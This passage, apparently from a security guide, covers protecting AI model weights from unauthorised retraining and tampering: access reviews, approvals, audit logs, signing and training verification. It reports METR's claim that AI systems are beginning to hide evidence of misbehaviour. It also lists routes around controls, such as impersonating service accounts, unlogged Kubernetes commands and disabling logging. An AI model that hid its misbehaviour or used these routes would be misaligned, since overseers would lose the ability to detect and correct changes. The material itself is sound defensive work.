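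Signing code doesn't protect against poisoned data. The draft requires all outside data to be held in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and people review at least a sample of what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. This version also has no measures specific to misaligned AI, although they expect defences against states to overlap with defences against misaligned AI.

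### The access review

Settings drift away from the design as people change jobs and engineers make exceptions. An access review brings them back. The order of the steps matters:

1. **Freeze the list.** Export the permissions at every write point on the same day, and save a copy that nobody can edit. Don't announce the date, or people may drop awkward permissions the day before and restore them afterwards.
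2. **Compare actual rights with approved rights.** Use effective permissions. Each difference is either a permission to remove or a mistake in the approved roles.
3. **Look for dangerous combinations.** For each person, add together all their roles, accounts and the agents they can instruct. Flag anyone who can train a model, approve it and release it. No single role may allow all three, but a person who moved from evaluation to research and later covered for a release manager could hold all the pieces.
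4. **Remove unused rights.** Start with permissions that nobody has used for 90 days, and check for jobs that run only once or twice a year.
5. **Record the exceptions.** Each one needs a reason, an owner and an end date on which software removes the permission.
6. **Recheck.** Export the list again and confirm that the removals happened. Do it once more a few days later.

The last check catches a common problem, where a permission comes back after a reviewer removes it. Many companies keep their settings in files, and a program regularly makes the live system match them. OpenAI's program did this on every change to its infrastructure, usually several times a day. If a reviewer removes a permission from the live system but not from the file, the program restores it. Once the file is correct, the same program helps by undoing unapproved changes to the live system.

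An exception needs to end on a specific date. In a goal it has since retired, Anthropic allowed one officer to approve a temporary internal deployment of a new model before its alignment audit was complete, as long as the company finished the audit and sought another approval "within a reasonable period of time". Anthropic promised to examine these decisions in its published risk reports, which is a real check. But software can't enforce a "reasonable period", and the person who granted the exception may also be the one who judges whether it has lasted too long.

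How often to repeat these checks depends partly on the standards a company has to meet. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* requires suppliers to audit access at least quarterly on systems that store OpenAI's data, and to disable credentials within one business day when someone leaves or transfers. For a developer's own staff, it also seems about right to review access quarterly and to remove it within the same week when someone leaves or transfers. Automatic comparison can run every night, since it takes almost no effort once somebody has written it.

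### Unused permissions and automatic approvals

AI developers seem to publish almost nothing about how many of their permissions go unused or how often approvers refuse a request. There is only indirect evidence on unused permissions. OpenAI thought over-permissive roles were common enough to build a tool against them, and Vertex AI's default account and LiteLLM's security scanner both had more access than they needed. These cases show that excess permissions arise easily, but not how many an ordinary developer has.

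A company can calculate the share of its permissions that are in use by dividing the number used in the past 90 days by the number granted. The share will probably be low, which is a good argument for the review, because removing unused permissions doesn't disrupt anyone's work.

Weak reviewing is harder to measure. At Anthropic, human and automated code review both missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, and Google and Microsoft accepted files from a Hugging Face bot that an attacker could have controlled. An outsider can't tell in either case whether the reviewer was careless or the flaw was hard to see. A low refusal rate is also ambiguous, because colleagues often settle disagreements before anyone makes a formal request. Review time is more informative, because someone who approves a 400-line change in eight seconds hasn't read it.

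The most direct test is to plant a few bad requests. A security engineer asks for access with a nonsensical reason, or proposes a change that plainly weakens a filter, and the company counts how many requests get through. Planting bad examples could also have helped Anthropic, which recently ran an extra oversight process over a sample of its post-training data and rewards to check them against its published principles for Claude. The process found nothing that existing reviews hadn't caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later repeat also flagged nothing. The data may well have been fine, but the evidence for that would have been much stronger if Anthropic had planted some bad examples and seen the process flag them.

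Requiring approval has some value even when the approver is careless, because an insider has to involve someone else and write down a false reason under their own name. This probably deters more people than the review catches, but it does little to stop someone using a stolen account.

AI agents that ask people for permission create the same difficulty on a larger scale, because an agent may ask dozens of times an hour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits on the files, networks and programs an agent can reach, instead of relying only on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards. For a write point, this means denying outright any permission the agent's work doesn't require, so that reviewers can concentrate on the few necessary requests.

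### Whether approvals slow research

Researchers rightly object that controls like these slow them down. OpenAI said in August 2026 that securing its research environments had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused some work after the Hugging Face break-in, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems.

That is strong evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own delays. But most of the delay came from isolating programs and networks in a hurry, while the work was already under way, so it shows little about how much asking a colleague to approve a change would slow work down. If anything, it suggests that companies should build controls before they urgently need them.

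Approvals take less work. If each of the invented developer's 40 engineers who merge training code makes five changes a week, and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing takes 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job in a company of 300. Waiting probably wastes more time than reviewing takes, because an engineer who waits half a day for a review has to stop or start something else. A company can reduce the wait by naming a reviewer for each shift.

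Anthropic replied to this objection in 2023, arguing that creative solutions can limit the effect on productivity and that even small laboratories can put two-party control in place. In 2025 it said its new rules for code hadn't significantly reduced engineering speed. Both times the company was judging its own policies, and it gave no measurements. Google's example is more persuasive, because a very large company deploys all its services on Borg through such a check. But those are finished services, while research code changes faster and is often thrown away.

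Thiergart and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by applying strict controls only near the weights. Outside the enclaves, AI models can write and run research experiments in confined environments without full human review. This should help a good deal with early experiments, but less with research that needs the weights themselves, such as studying a model's internal workings, because a researcher would have to get every new script tested and signed before running it.

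Nobody seems to know yet how much the strictest measures reduce productivity. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure the loss of productivity, and planned to move some systems that serve models into isolated environments soon. Its update gave no figure for the loss. Until somebody publishes one, it is sensible to require approval for changes that reach shared code, shared data or users, but not for private experiments.

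### Executives who can override the rules

Executives should not have a role that lets them change a model, since their work doesn't require one. A chief executive who wants a different system prompt can ask an engineer to propose it, and a second engineer reviews it like any other change. This stops an executive from secretly changing the model through an old administrator account. Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including chief executives, which would require at least these measures.

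The approval rule doesn't block an order from an executive, who can tell both engineers what to do and can dismiss or promote them. In many cases such an order is legitimate, because somebody has to decide how the product behaves. It is harder to judge an executive who changes the approval rule itself, so that a change the old rule would have blocked now counts as authorised. The software can't determine who should have the power to change the rule.

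But it can ensure that other people find out. When someone changes an approval rule, or uses an executive's authority to overrule a refusal, a system that the executive's own staff don't run could automatically notify the board and the head of security. OpenAI does something similar for its governance framework, presenting material updates to a committee of the board and publishing them, with reasons, within 30 days. But somebody could alter a model in an afternoon, so notice of a change to an approval rule should go out at once. Approvers also need a way to refuse without going through the person who gave the order, for example by contacting a named board member.

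### Six roles and seven write points

The invented developer defines six roles for its people and programs. A dash means that the role has no write access.

| Role (invented developer) | Training data store | Training code repository | Job scheduler | Checkpoint store | Model registry | Evaluation repository | Serving configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | With approval | With approval | Alone | – | – | – | – |
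| AI coding agent | – | With approval | – | – | – | – | – |
| Evaluation engineer | – | – | – | – | – | With approval | – |
| Release manager | – | – | – | – | With approval | – | With approval |
| Training pipeline | – | – | – | Alone | – | – | – |
| Cluster administrator | – | – | Alone | – | – | – | – |

Nine of the table's 42 cells allow a change, and six of those need a second approver. The approver must be a person, and can't be the one who instructed the agent that wrote the change. No role can both train a model and release it. The developer also bars anyone from holding the researcher and release manager roles together, since that person could then do both.

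Under the roles and approvals in the table, most of the 86 people who could change the model alone through the checkpoint store no longer can. The 12 people named on the store and the 26 group members lose their direct access, because only the training pipeline's role can write there. This role also covers the programs that convert and compress checkpoints, and it can add files but not replace them. The 40 people who merged training code alone now need a reviewer, as do the people who edited the release pipelines. Those who could start a program still can, but they can no longer choose what it overwrites.

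The six cloud administrators have no row because the account system isn't a write point. They could still grant themselves access, so the developer moves the account system's permission settings into the code repository, where changes to them need a second approver, as all code changes do.

That leaves four people with emergency access. None is a cluster administrator, because cluster administrators can already change the scheduler alone, and an emergency account would let one person both start a run and release the result.

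So on paper the number falls from 86 to four. The five cluster administrators are the most likely to have access that the table doesn't show. The table limits them to the scheduler, which should run only approved code on approved data, but they also maintain the machines that run the scheduler and the training jobs. If one of them can log in to such a machine and use the training pipeline's account, they can change checkpoints even though the table gives them no permission to.

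## Using logs to match every change to an approval

After redesigning its roles, the invented developer believes that only four people can change its model on their own. It can check this against its logs, which record what people and programs actually did. A bad change usually looks like the thousands of ordinary ones around it, so the logs aren't much help by themselves. The developer has to match each recorded change to the approval that should have preceded it, which is called reconciliation, and explain every change that has no match.

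### What to record

The log has to cover the account system's events as well as the seven write points, because someone could grant themselves access, make a change and remove the access before the next review.

| Where | Events to record | Approval to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Training data store | Files added, replaced or deleted; edits to the list of sources | The approved version of the dataset |
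| Training code repository | Merges; changes to the lock on the main branch | The review of that change |
| Job scheduler | Job starts, with their code, data and settings; new or edited schedules | Approved code and dataset versions |
| Checkpoint store | Files added, replaced or deleted | The approved job that should have produced the file |
| Model registry | Promotions and edits to entries | Two people's approval of that exact file |
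| Evaluation repository | Changes to tests, scoring and thresholds; overruled results | The review, or a named person's decision |
| Serving configuration | Changes to prompts, templates and routing; every model file that a server loads | The reviewed version; the registry entry |
| Account system | New permissions, group members and keys | The access request |
| Emergency access | Every use, and everything the person did | The examination on the next working day |

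Here is an invented record of one checkpoint write:

```
time        13 September, 14:10:42 UTC
identity    training pipeline (service account)
started by  Ana
action      add checkpoint
file        assistant/job-212/step-40000
hash        8f3a...
job         212
approval    code change 5177, dataset version 88
machine     node 14
result      allowed
```

The "started by" field is easy to leave out and hard to reconstruct later. Google Cloud's logs record the account that made a call, but when that account is one of Google's own service accounts, the log replaces the caller's network address with "private", even if a user triggered the call (Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* lists such exceptions). An investigator looking into the kind of Vertex AI job that Unit 42 studied might therefore find a service account and no address, and would have only the job number to identify the person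 who started the job.

The record needs the file's hash because somebody could later replace the file without changing its name. Logging refused attempts is also worthwhile, because someone looking for a way in will probably fail a few times first.

For deployments, Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording who approved the model, what testing it went through and how it was meant to behave. Companies will be tempted to leave out the intended behaviour, but without it, an investigator looking at a strange answer six months later may be unable to tell whether someone tampered with the model or designed it that way.

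### Writes that cloud platforms don't record by default

As of 2026, none of the three largest cloud providers records writes to ordinary stored files unless the customer asks, though a company could easily assume that its provider already keeps these records.

On AWS, the logging service CloudTrail records changes to a storage bucket itself by default, but not reads or writes of the files inside it, according to AWS's *WKLD.07*. The customer has to turn on file-level logging and pay extra for it. Even then, the file-level records don't appear on CloudTrail's event history page, according to AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event*. An engineer who looks only there could conclude that nobody has touched the files. The basic logging settings also cover only general-purpose buckets. Checkpoints stored in a directory bucket need the advanced settings,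 according to AWS's *Logging data events*.

Google Cloud logs administrators' changes, and nobody can switch this off. It doesn't log writes to a customer's data unless the customer enables this, except in its BigQuery database. It also produces no audit logs for resources that are open to the public, so if a developer makes the serious mistake of letting anyone on the internet write to a storage bucket, the audit log won't show who wrote to it.

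Microsoft's cloud, Azure, doesn't collect logs from individual resources by default, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*. These logs include writes to stored files. After a customer creates a diagnostic setting, records should start to arrive within 90 minutes. An older Azure logging feature recorded requests only on a "best-effort basis", as Tenable's *3.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service* notes, so a company that still uses it can't treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

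Volume and cost are the main reasons for these defaults, but they are weak reasons not to log writes to a checkpoint store. Most of the traffic there is reads, and a customer can choose to log only writes. The invented developer saves checkpoints 1,240 times in 30 days. Even at 500 files per save, that makes 620,000 records, which is very little for a modern logging system. Once logging is on, an engineer can add a harmless file to each store and check that the record appears in the log.

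### Shared accounts, short retention and editable logs

If people share an account, as when all five cluster administrators log in as "admin", even complete logs may not identify who made a change. Personal accounts solve this for staff, but programs often have to share an account, which is another reason to record who started each task.

Companies tend to decide how long to keep logs based on money and habit, and they choose a period that suits outages, which people notice at once. Tampering can take much longer to surface. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined attack, the developer discovers that its coding agent was poisoned only after nine months. Developers should keep a log of changes at least until every model trained or released during the period it covers is out of service. The invented developer keeps its logs for 90 days, so its record of a malicious change would be gone if the tampering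 surfaced nine months later.

The hardest gap to close is that some administrators can edit or switch off the log, and they often have the most access to the model as well. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, someone with the right permission can disable the logging of data writes. Doing so changes a setting, so it should leave an entry in the administrators' log, which nobody can disable. That entry helps only if someone outside the administrators' team gets an alert when logging stops.

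### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones, usually until a date the company sets in advance. Azure customers can send their logs to this kind of storage, which Microsoft calls immutable. The company should keep the storage in a separate cloud account whose administrators have no access to the model.

A hash chain doesn't prevent edits but reveals them. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, and its own hash covers everything in the record, including that earlier hash. Here are three invented records, with hashes shortened to four characters (a common real one has 64):

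```
Record 1  09:00  job 212 adds checkpoint A         previous 0000  hash 7c1e
Record 2  09:20  administrator replaces A          previous 7c1e  hash a93b
Record 3  09:45  release manager promotes A        previous a93b  hash 52d0
```

Suppose the administrator later edits record 2, replacing the word "replaces" with "reads". The hash of record 2 changes, say to 1f66, but record 3 still contains the old hash, a93b. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

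The administrator could also put 1f66 into record 3 and recompute that record's hash. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would end in a different value, such as e408 instead of 52d0. The security team can detect this if it received a copy of the latest hash at 10:00 and kept it where the administrator can't access it. The team can also use this copy to detect the deletion of record 3, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two records.

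So much of the protection comes from the copy kept elsewhere. The more often the company makes one, the less time an attacker has to rewrite recent records. With hourly copies, the attacker has at most an hour. Neither a chain nor append-only storage helps if the system never recorded an event or if a record was false when the system wrote it.

### Connecting the tested, approved and served weights

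A log of approvals proves little if the servers run a different file from the one the company tested. The company can use a hash to check that the files match. The evaluation system computes the hash of the file it tests and puts it in the report. Two people approve a registry entry that contains the same hash. Each server hashes the model file when loading it and doesn't start if that hash isn't in the registry.

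But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can edit the registry could replace both the file and its recorded hash. A signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main open format for signing models, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The signing program lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, signs the list once, and saves the result in a small separate file, so the model doesn't change. The list can cover configuration files as well as weights, so editing a chat template makes the signature check fail, just as editing the weights would. A company can protect its system prompt in the same way by putting it in the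 folder before signing.

The format accepts several kinds of key, including ones that a company generates itself without an outside authority. This makes the format easy to adopt but makes it more important for a server to confirm that the release team signed the model, since an attacker can produce a valid signature with their own key.

Signing tools were usable by 2026. The public library had reached *model-signing 1.1.1*, and NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signing format has been slower to cover a model's history. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that fields for custom information were still to come, and that they hoped to add details such as training data sources and hardware. Google (2025) wanted to extend signing to datasets and eventually to tamper-proof records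 that software could read after a compromise.

Until then, a company can write its own lineage record for each model and include it in the signed folder. The record is a short file that lists the code version, dataset version, starting checkpoint and settings used to produce the model. If the company later finds poisoned documents in dataset version 88, it can search these records for every model trained on that version.

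OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) says the remaining question is how quickly organisations can adopt signing. The case for adopting it is strong, but a signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed particular files, not that the model is safe. If someone poisons the training data and nobody notices, the pipeline will sign the poisoned model like any other, and every later signature check will pass.

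Separate signing keys reduce the danger somewhat. The training pipeline signs to confirm that a run produced the file, the evaluation system signs to confirm that the file passed its tests, and the approvers sign to allow its release. A server that requires all three signatures will reject a file from an attacker who has stolen only one key, but a file with a backdoor that the tests miss can still receive all three.

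### Checking a model during training

During training there is no finished file whose hash a reviewer could check. A reviewer could instead rerun the training from the recorded code and data and compare the resulting weights with the originals, but they usually won't match, even if nobody has cheated.

Rounding can make a rerun of the same training differ from the original. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, so adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Chips used for training split long sums among thousands of small units and combine the results in an order that depends on the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that over a whole run these differences can build up into different weights and different answers. A reviewer whose rerun doesn't match the original can't tell whether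 the cause was rounding or tampering.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the ambiguity by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the code and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and should get exactly the same numbers.

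Donaghy and colleagues estimate that their method is about five times slower than optimised training, excluding the hashing. With a hash at every step, six machines processed 169,400 tokens a second, against 1,136,000 for the ordinary software, so the real run was about 6.7 times slower. They expect to remove most of the hashing overhead by computing the hashes on the training chips. Even then, a fivefold slowdown would be very hard to justify for a large commercial model.

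An exact replay confirms that the declared data produced the weights, but not that the data was clean. It also has to cover nearly 81,000 steps, which is why Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to check different ones. Checking only a few steps would be risky because an attacker could fit all the poisoned data into one. A step in the main phase of training used about 4.7 million tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents in Banerjee and Aarne's example total about 287,000. The backdoor might not survive the rest of training, but a reviewer who replayed 800 random steps would have only about a 1% chance of detecting the attempt.

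*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. Software running beside the training program records each step in a signed, hash-chained log. Each record contains short fingerprints of the weights before and after the step, and a hash of the data used. The "before" fingerprint has to match the previous step's "after" fingerprint, which makes it hard to swap the weights between steps unnoticed. The software also replays a random share of the steps to check that the declared calculation produces the recorded "after" fingerprint.

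On a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest tested, this added at most 19% to the running time and 11% to memory use. The chance of detection rises with the number of steps the attacker falsifies. If the software replays 1% of steps, it has a 1% chance of catching a single false step but about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300.

The main weakness against insiders is that the recording software runs on the same machine as the training program. The fast version relies on the trainer being unable to alter or extract its deliberately obscured code. That may be enough to stop a researcher from exaggerating a result in a paper, which is the problem Liu and Sharma set out to solve, but a cluster administrator with full control of the machine and months to work on it would be harder to stop.

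*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) moves the checker into a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that the machine's administrators aren't supposed to be able to read or alter. The checker recomputes a sample of steps, stops the training if a result differs by more than a set tolerance, and issues a certificate at the end. A tolerance wide enough for ordinary rounding differences also lets small deliberate changes through, so the design tracks differences within the tolerance separately. *OVIG* (2026), which also allows for harmless numerical variation, calls trusted hardware an important but incomplete safeguard because researchers keep finding ways to attack it.

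None of this research shows that the methods work on the largest models, but a developer can already hash every checkpoint as a job saves it and have the job verify that hash whenever it resumes, so that nobody can swap the file in between. The developer can also replay short stretches of training on its own machines. Common training software has a mode that gives identical results on the same hardware, and an internal reviewer, unlike an outsider, has that hardware. This mode can slow training, so the developer may want it only for its most important runs.

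### Matching 1,240 writes

The invented developer checks the writes made to its checkpoint store in the first 30 days after it changed its roles. A program treats all the files from one save as a single write and looks for an approved job that matches it. A write matches only if the job used approved code and data, was running at the time and was supposed to save to that folder. If the program checked only the job number, someone could attach a real number to an unauthorised write.

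| Checkpoint writes in 30 days (invented developer) | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched to an approved job | 1,226 |
| Format conversions | 11 |
| Emergency access | 2 |
| Unexplained | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,240** |

The program leaves 14 writes for a person to explain. Eleven came from conversion programs, which start automatically when a new checkpoint appears and so have no job in the scheduler. An engineer shouldn't accept that explanation from the file name alone, because someone could pass off a swapped model as a conversion. She repeats each conversion from the approved original in an isolated environment, and all 11 results match the stored files. The developer then changes the programs to record which checkpoint they started from, so that these writes will match automatically next month.

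An on-call engineer made two of the writes through emergency access, replacing damaged checkpoints on a Saturday. The alert went out at the time, and a colleague examined both files on Monday. Without a record of that examination, these two writes would also have counted as unexplained.

The developer also checks that every approved job that finished has a matching write in the log. If the write is missing, either the job or the logging failed. Every file in the store should also have a record of its arrival. A file without one means that somebody wrote to the store by a route the log doesn't cover, which is more serious than a logged write with no approval.

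### The one unexplained write

At 03:10 on a Sunday, the training pipeline's account added a new version of a safety classifier. The record has a job number but no approval.

The engineer finds in the scheduler that the job belongs to a monthly schedule. An employee who left in the spring had set it up two years earlier. The scheduler checks for approved code and data when someone submits a job, but not when a stored schedule starts one, so schedules older than the rule never go through the check. The developer's earlier search had listed the account but hadn't examined every schedule that runs under it.

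She next checks the job's training data. The job used every file in one folder, and the data store's log shows that only the usual import of staff-labelled examples had added files there since the previous run. The registry has no entry for the new classifier, and no server has loaded a file with its hash, so it reached no users.

The earlier versions matter more because one of them still screens users' messages. A release manager promoted it in April, before promotions needed a second person. The engineer can't tell who added files to the folder before its training run, because the logs go back only 90 days. She tests the classifier and finds nothing wrong, but she can't rule out a backdoor. The developer therefore trains a replacement on approved data and withdraws the old one.

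It also deletes the schedule, makes the scheduler check approvals every time a job starts, and extends the retention period. The retraining was unauthorised under its own rules, although nobody had meant any harm and the employee responsible had left.

### What a sample of sixty would have missed

Auditors often check a random sample instead of every record, which makes sense when someone has to retrieve each file by hand. But if an auditor samples 60 of the 1,240 writes and finds an approval for every one, many of the other 1,180 could still be unapproved.

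If a share p of all writes lacks approval, the chance that 60 random ones all have it is about (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. An auditor who finds approvals for all 60 can therefore say, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that no more than about 60 of the 1,240 writes (5%) lack approval.

In the developer's case, a sample of 60 would have had about a 50% chance of containing none of the 14 unmatched writes, and less than a 5% chance of containing the old schedule's write. To be 95% sure of including one particular write, the auditor would have to check 1,178 of them, so it is simpler to check them all with a program, which can do it in minutes.

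Sampling is still the right method for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the approver had good reason to approve the change. A reviewer can carefully read a sample of 60 approvals a month, but not all 1,226.

### Why most alerts are false

Some companies rely on software that learns what normal activity looks like and raises alerts about unusual activity. Suppose an excellent program of this kind detects 90% of bad writes and wrongly flags only 1% of good ones. If one of the 1,240 writes is bad, the program will produce on average 0.9 true alerts and 12.4 false ones, so only about 7% of its alerts will be real.

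Because bad writes are so rare, improving the detection rate from 90% to 100% hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 42%.

Reconciliation also gave the engineer 14 writes to investigate, and one was a real problem, again about 7%. But reconciliation finds every logged write that lacks an approval, and the developer can remove the cause of most false leads, as it did with the conversions. The two methods also work well together. If the alert program ranks only the 14 unmatched writes, and performs as well on them as on the rest, about 87% of its alerts will be real.

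Alerts are most valuable for catching a bad change that has an approval, such as one that two colleagues agreed on or that an attacker approved with a second stolen account. Reconciliation won't flag such a change, because it matches an approval. At the checkpoint store, 13 alerts a month are manageable, and worth reviewing for some protection against this. At the training data store, where a million files might arrive in a month, the same 1% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false alarms, and people would soon stop reading them.

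## Testing whether unauthorised retraining is blocked

The hypothetical developer found its old retraining schedule in its logs only after the schedule had produced a classifier nobody had approved. To find gaps like this earlier, the developer can attempt forbidden changes itself and check whether its systems block them. It first has to define "blocked", because a company can keep a retrained model from reaching users without stopping the retraining.

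### What a person needs to replace a model

To replace a served model with a retrained one, someone must be able to read the weights, run training, save the result and deploy it. A different control blocks each step.

| What the person needs | What stops them | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A readable copy of the weights | Encryption, narrow roles, isolated storage | The weights are unencrypted in memory while the model runs; backups and retired versions are copies too |
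| A place to train | A scheduler that accepts only approved code and data | The person can rent chips elsewhere |
| Somewhere to save the result | A store where only the training pipeline can write | Someone may be able to use the pipeline's identity |
| A route into service | Two people's approval, and servers that load only files listed in the registry | The check may not cover adapters or old versions |

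Many of RAND's controls for weights concern the readable copy. They include keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices and separating the systems that process them from the rest of the network. RAND also recommends regular backups, which are sensible but create more copies to protect.

Since the person needs all four things, the company is safe if any one control holds. But the controls don't fail independently, because one login may get past several of them. An administrator of the training machines may be able to read the weights, train on them and save the result, which leaves only the control on the route into service. If each control failed one time in ten, the chance of failure against that administrator would be one in ten, compared with one in 10,000 if all four controls failed independently.

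Blocking unauthorised models from deployment protects the company's users, but it doesn't stop someone from retraining a copy elsewhere. A person who gets the weights onto rented machines can train away the model's refusals and offer the result to others without touching the company's scheduler or registry. Only restricting who can read the weights prevents this, and a company that publishes its weights has given up that control.

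The company should therefore claim only that nobody can retrain a model on its machines, or release a retrained model to its users, without the approvals its rules require. It can test that claim, but tests on its own systems can't show whether someone is retraining a stolen copy.

### The test procedure

1. Write down the expected result for each role at each write point.
2. Simulate the permissions, and correct any that give a different result.
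3. Make harmless real attempts on a decoy model, using an account that has only the role under test.
4. Confirm that the system refused each forbidden attempt, logged it and alerted someone.
5. Repeat after every permission change.

The team has to agree on the expected results before testing because people are good at explaining surprises away. If a tester discovers that evaluation staff can start training jobs, a colleague will probably think of a reason why they need to. That is harder to argue if everyone has already agreed on a table that lists evaluation staff as blocked.

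The invented developer already has such a table from designing its roles. The system should refuse the change in 33 of the table's 42 cells, allow it in three, and allow it only with a second person's approval in the other six. The tester tries those six both with and without approval and the rest once, which makes 48 attempts. At ten minutes each, they take eight hours. A script can repeat most of them later.

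An unauthorised retraining attempt can fail for reasons other than the access control, such as a mistyped folder name or a network outage. To rule these out, the tester makes the same request from an account that does have permission. If that request also fails, the first failure isn't evidence that the control works.

The tester also looks for the log entry and asks whoever should have received the alert whether it arrived. Alerting on every refused request would overwhelm the security team, because people often mistype things. A decoy makes it easier to choose which refusals should trigger an alert. Nobody has any reason to write to it outside a test, so the company can treat every other attempt as suspicious.

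The tester should also try to switch off the logging under each role. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants companies to treat the tools that monitor their systems as critical to security.

Some permission changes are easy to overlook. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a cluster. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a new account can inherit all the rights of a deleted account with the same name. A company that retests only after editing a role would miss this, which is a good reason to run the script every night as well.

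The script needs an account for every role, so anyone who can edit it can act as both a researcher and a release manager, a combination the developer otherwise forbids. The script therefore belongs in the inventory of programs with write access, and changes to it need a second approver.

### What simulators leave out

A policy simulator checks whether the permission rules would allow a request. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, the tool sends no real request, so a tester can safely check whether a researcher would be allowed to delete every checkpoint. It returns "allowed" or "denied" and often identifies the policy responsible. It can also evaluate a draft policy before anyone applies it. Simulation takes minutes, so it makes sense to do it first.

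But the simulator's answer can differ from what the live system does. AWS gives the example of role chaining, where an identity takes on one role and uses it to take on another. This is a serious gap when the tester is looking for borrowed access. The simulator also doesn't support one type of organisation-wide limit on resources.

Mistakes in the input can also make the simulator's result wrong. Outside the web console, the tester has to supply the checkpoint store's own policy, because the simulator doesn't fetch it. The tester must also supply most of the facts a permission depends on, such as whether the person logged in with a second factor. If a rule requires the second factor and the tester forgets to say that the person used it, the simulator can report "denied" for a request that the live system would allow. AWS advises customers to check the live system after using the simulator.

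Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a similarly named tool with a different purpose. The tool replays access attempts from the last 90 days under the current and proposed rules, and lists those whose result would change. This helps a company avoid locking people out of their work, but it's a poor test of whether dangerous access exists, because someone who has never used a permission has left no attempt to replay.

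The tool also can't evaluate permissions with conditions, and it doesn't support models on Google's AI platform. It fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 log entries for the period. The invented developer saves checkpoints about 41 times a day. If each save wrote 500 files and each file produced one entry, the developer would pass the limit in about six hours. The results come with a list of the permissions that the tool couldn't simulate, and a tester should read that list before trusting the rest.

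Both tools check only the permissions in their own cloud. They would have missed Dev, the engineer whose merged code ran inside the training job, because the code host controlled his access.

### Trying the indirect routes

A live attempt tests the whole system, including settings that everyone has forgotten. It takes more work than a simulation because someone has to prepare accounts and a decoy, and it can do damage if done carelessly. It also misses any route that nobody tries.

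A cluster administrator who can't write to the checkpoint store directly may still be able to do so by borrowing the training pipeline's identity, as Grace could. A blocked direct write is therefore not enough for a cell to pass. For each cell, the tester should also go through the inventory of programs that can write to that store and check whether the role can edit the program, trigger it, or run something else under its account.

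On a Kubernetes cluster, users can often act through accounts other than their own. Anyone who may start programs in a namespace, a named section of the cluster, can run them as any service account in that section. Other permissions let their holder issue a token for an existing service account or impersonate another user. The checkpoint store's settings page shows none of these permissions.

Kubernetes also has a superuser group whose members skip every permission check, even if an administrator removes their roles. One permission that looks read-only lets its holder run commands inside other people's programs without leaving an entry in the audit log. A tester who relied on the log would therefore record a successful attempt as a failure. It is safer to compare the decoy's hash before and after the attempt, and to look for new files beside it.

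### Cases that a settings review misses

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through a product. The customer uploads examples, and the product trains an adapter on them. The scheduler's settings list the product's service account but not the people who can use the product, who may include any employee with a customer account. This omission is harmless if the adapter only serves that customer. To check this, the tester can fine-tune the decoy through the product and then try to attach the adapter to a service that other users share. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies count the people with fine-tuning access separately from those who can only query a model and those who can reach its weights.

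Adapters can also bypass a check that works for the main weights. A server may compare its model file with the registry at startup, then load adapters hours later without checking them. To test this, a tester asks a server running the decoy to load a harmless adapter that isn't in the registry.

Rollback is hard to control because the old version has a valid signature and somebody once approved it. The invented developer lets on-call engineers restore earlier versions quickly, but it has withdrawn a safety classifier whose training data it couldn't account for. An engineer in a hurry might restore that classifier. To check that this is blocked, the tester marks an old version of the decoy as withdrawn and tries to restore it. The attempt should fail even though the file passes every signature check.

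The scheduler checks a training job's code and data when the job starts, so if someone changes the files in the data folder while the job is paused, it may resume on data that nobody approved. To test for this, the tester starts a tiny job on the decoy, pauses it, swaps one harmless dataset for another and tries to resume the job. The scheduler should refuse, but it can do so only if the approval covers the data's hash and not just the folder's name.

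Emergency access is the one case where the forbidden change should succeed. To test it, someone who holds the emergency account uses it to change the decoy, and the tester checks that the alert goes out, that the access ends on time, and that no new key or scheduled job remains afterwards. The drill also shows whether the account works at all, so a lost key can be discovered before an outage.

### Keeping the test safe

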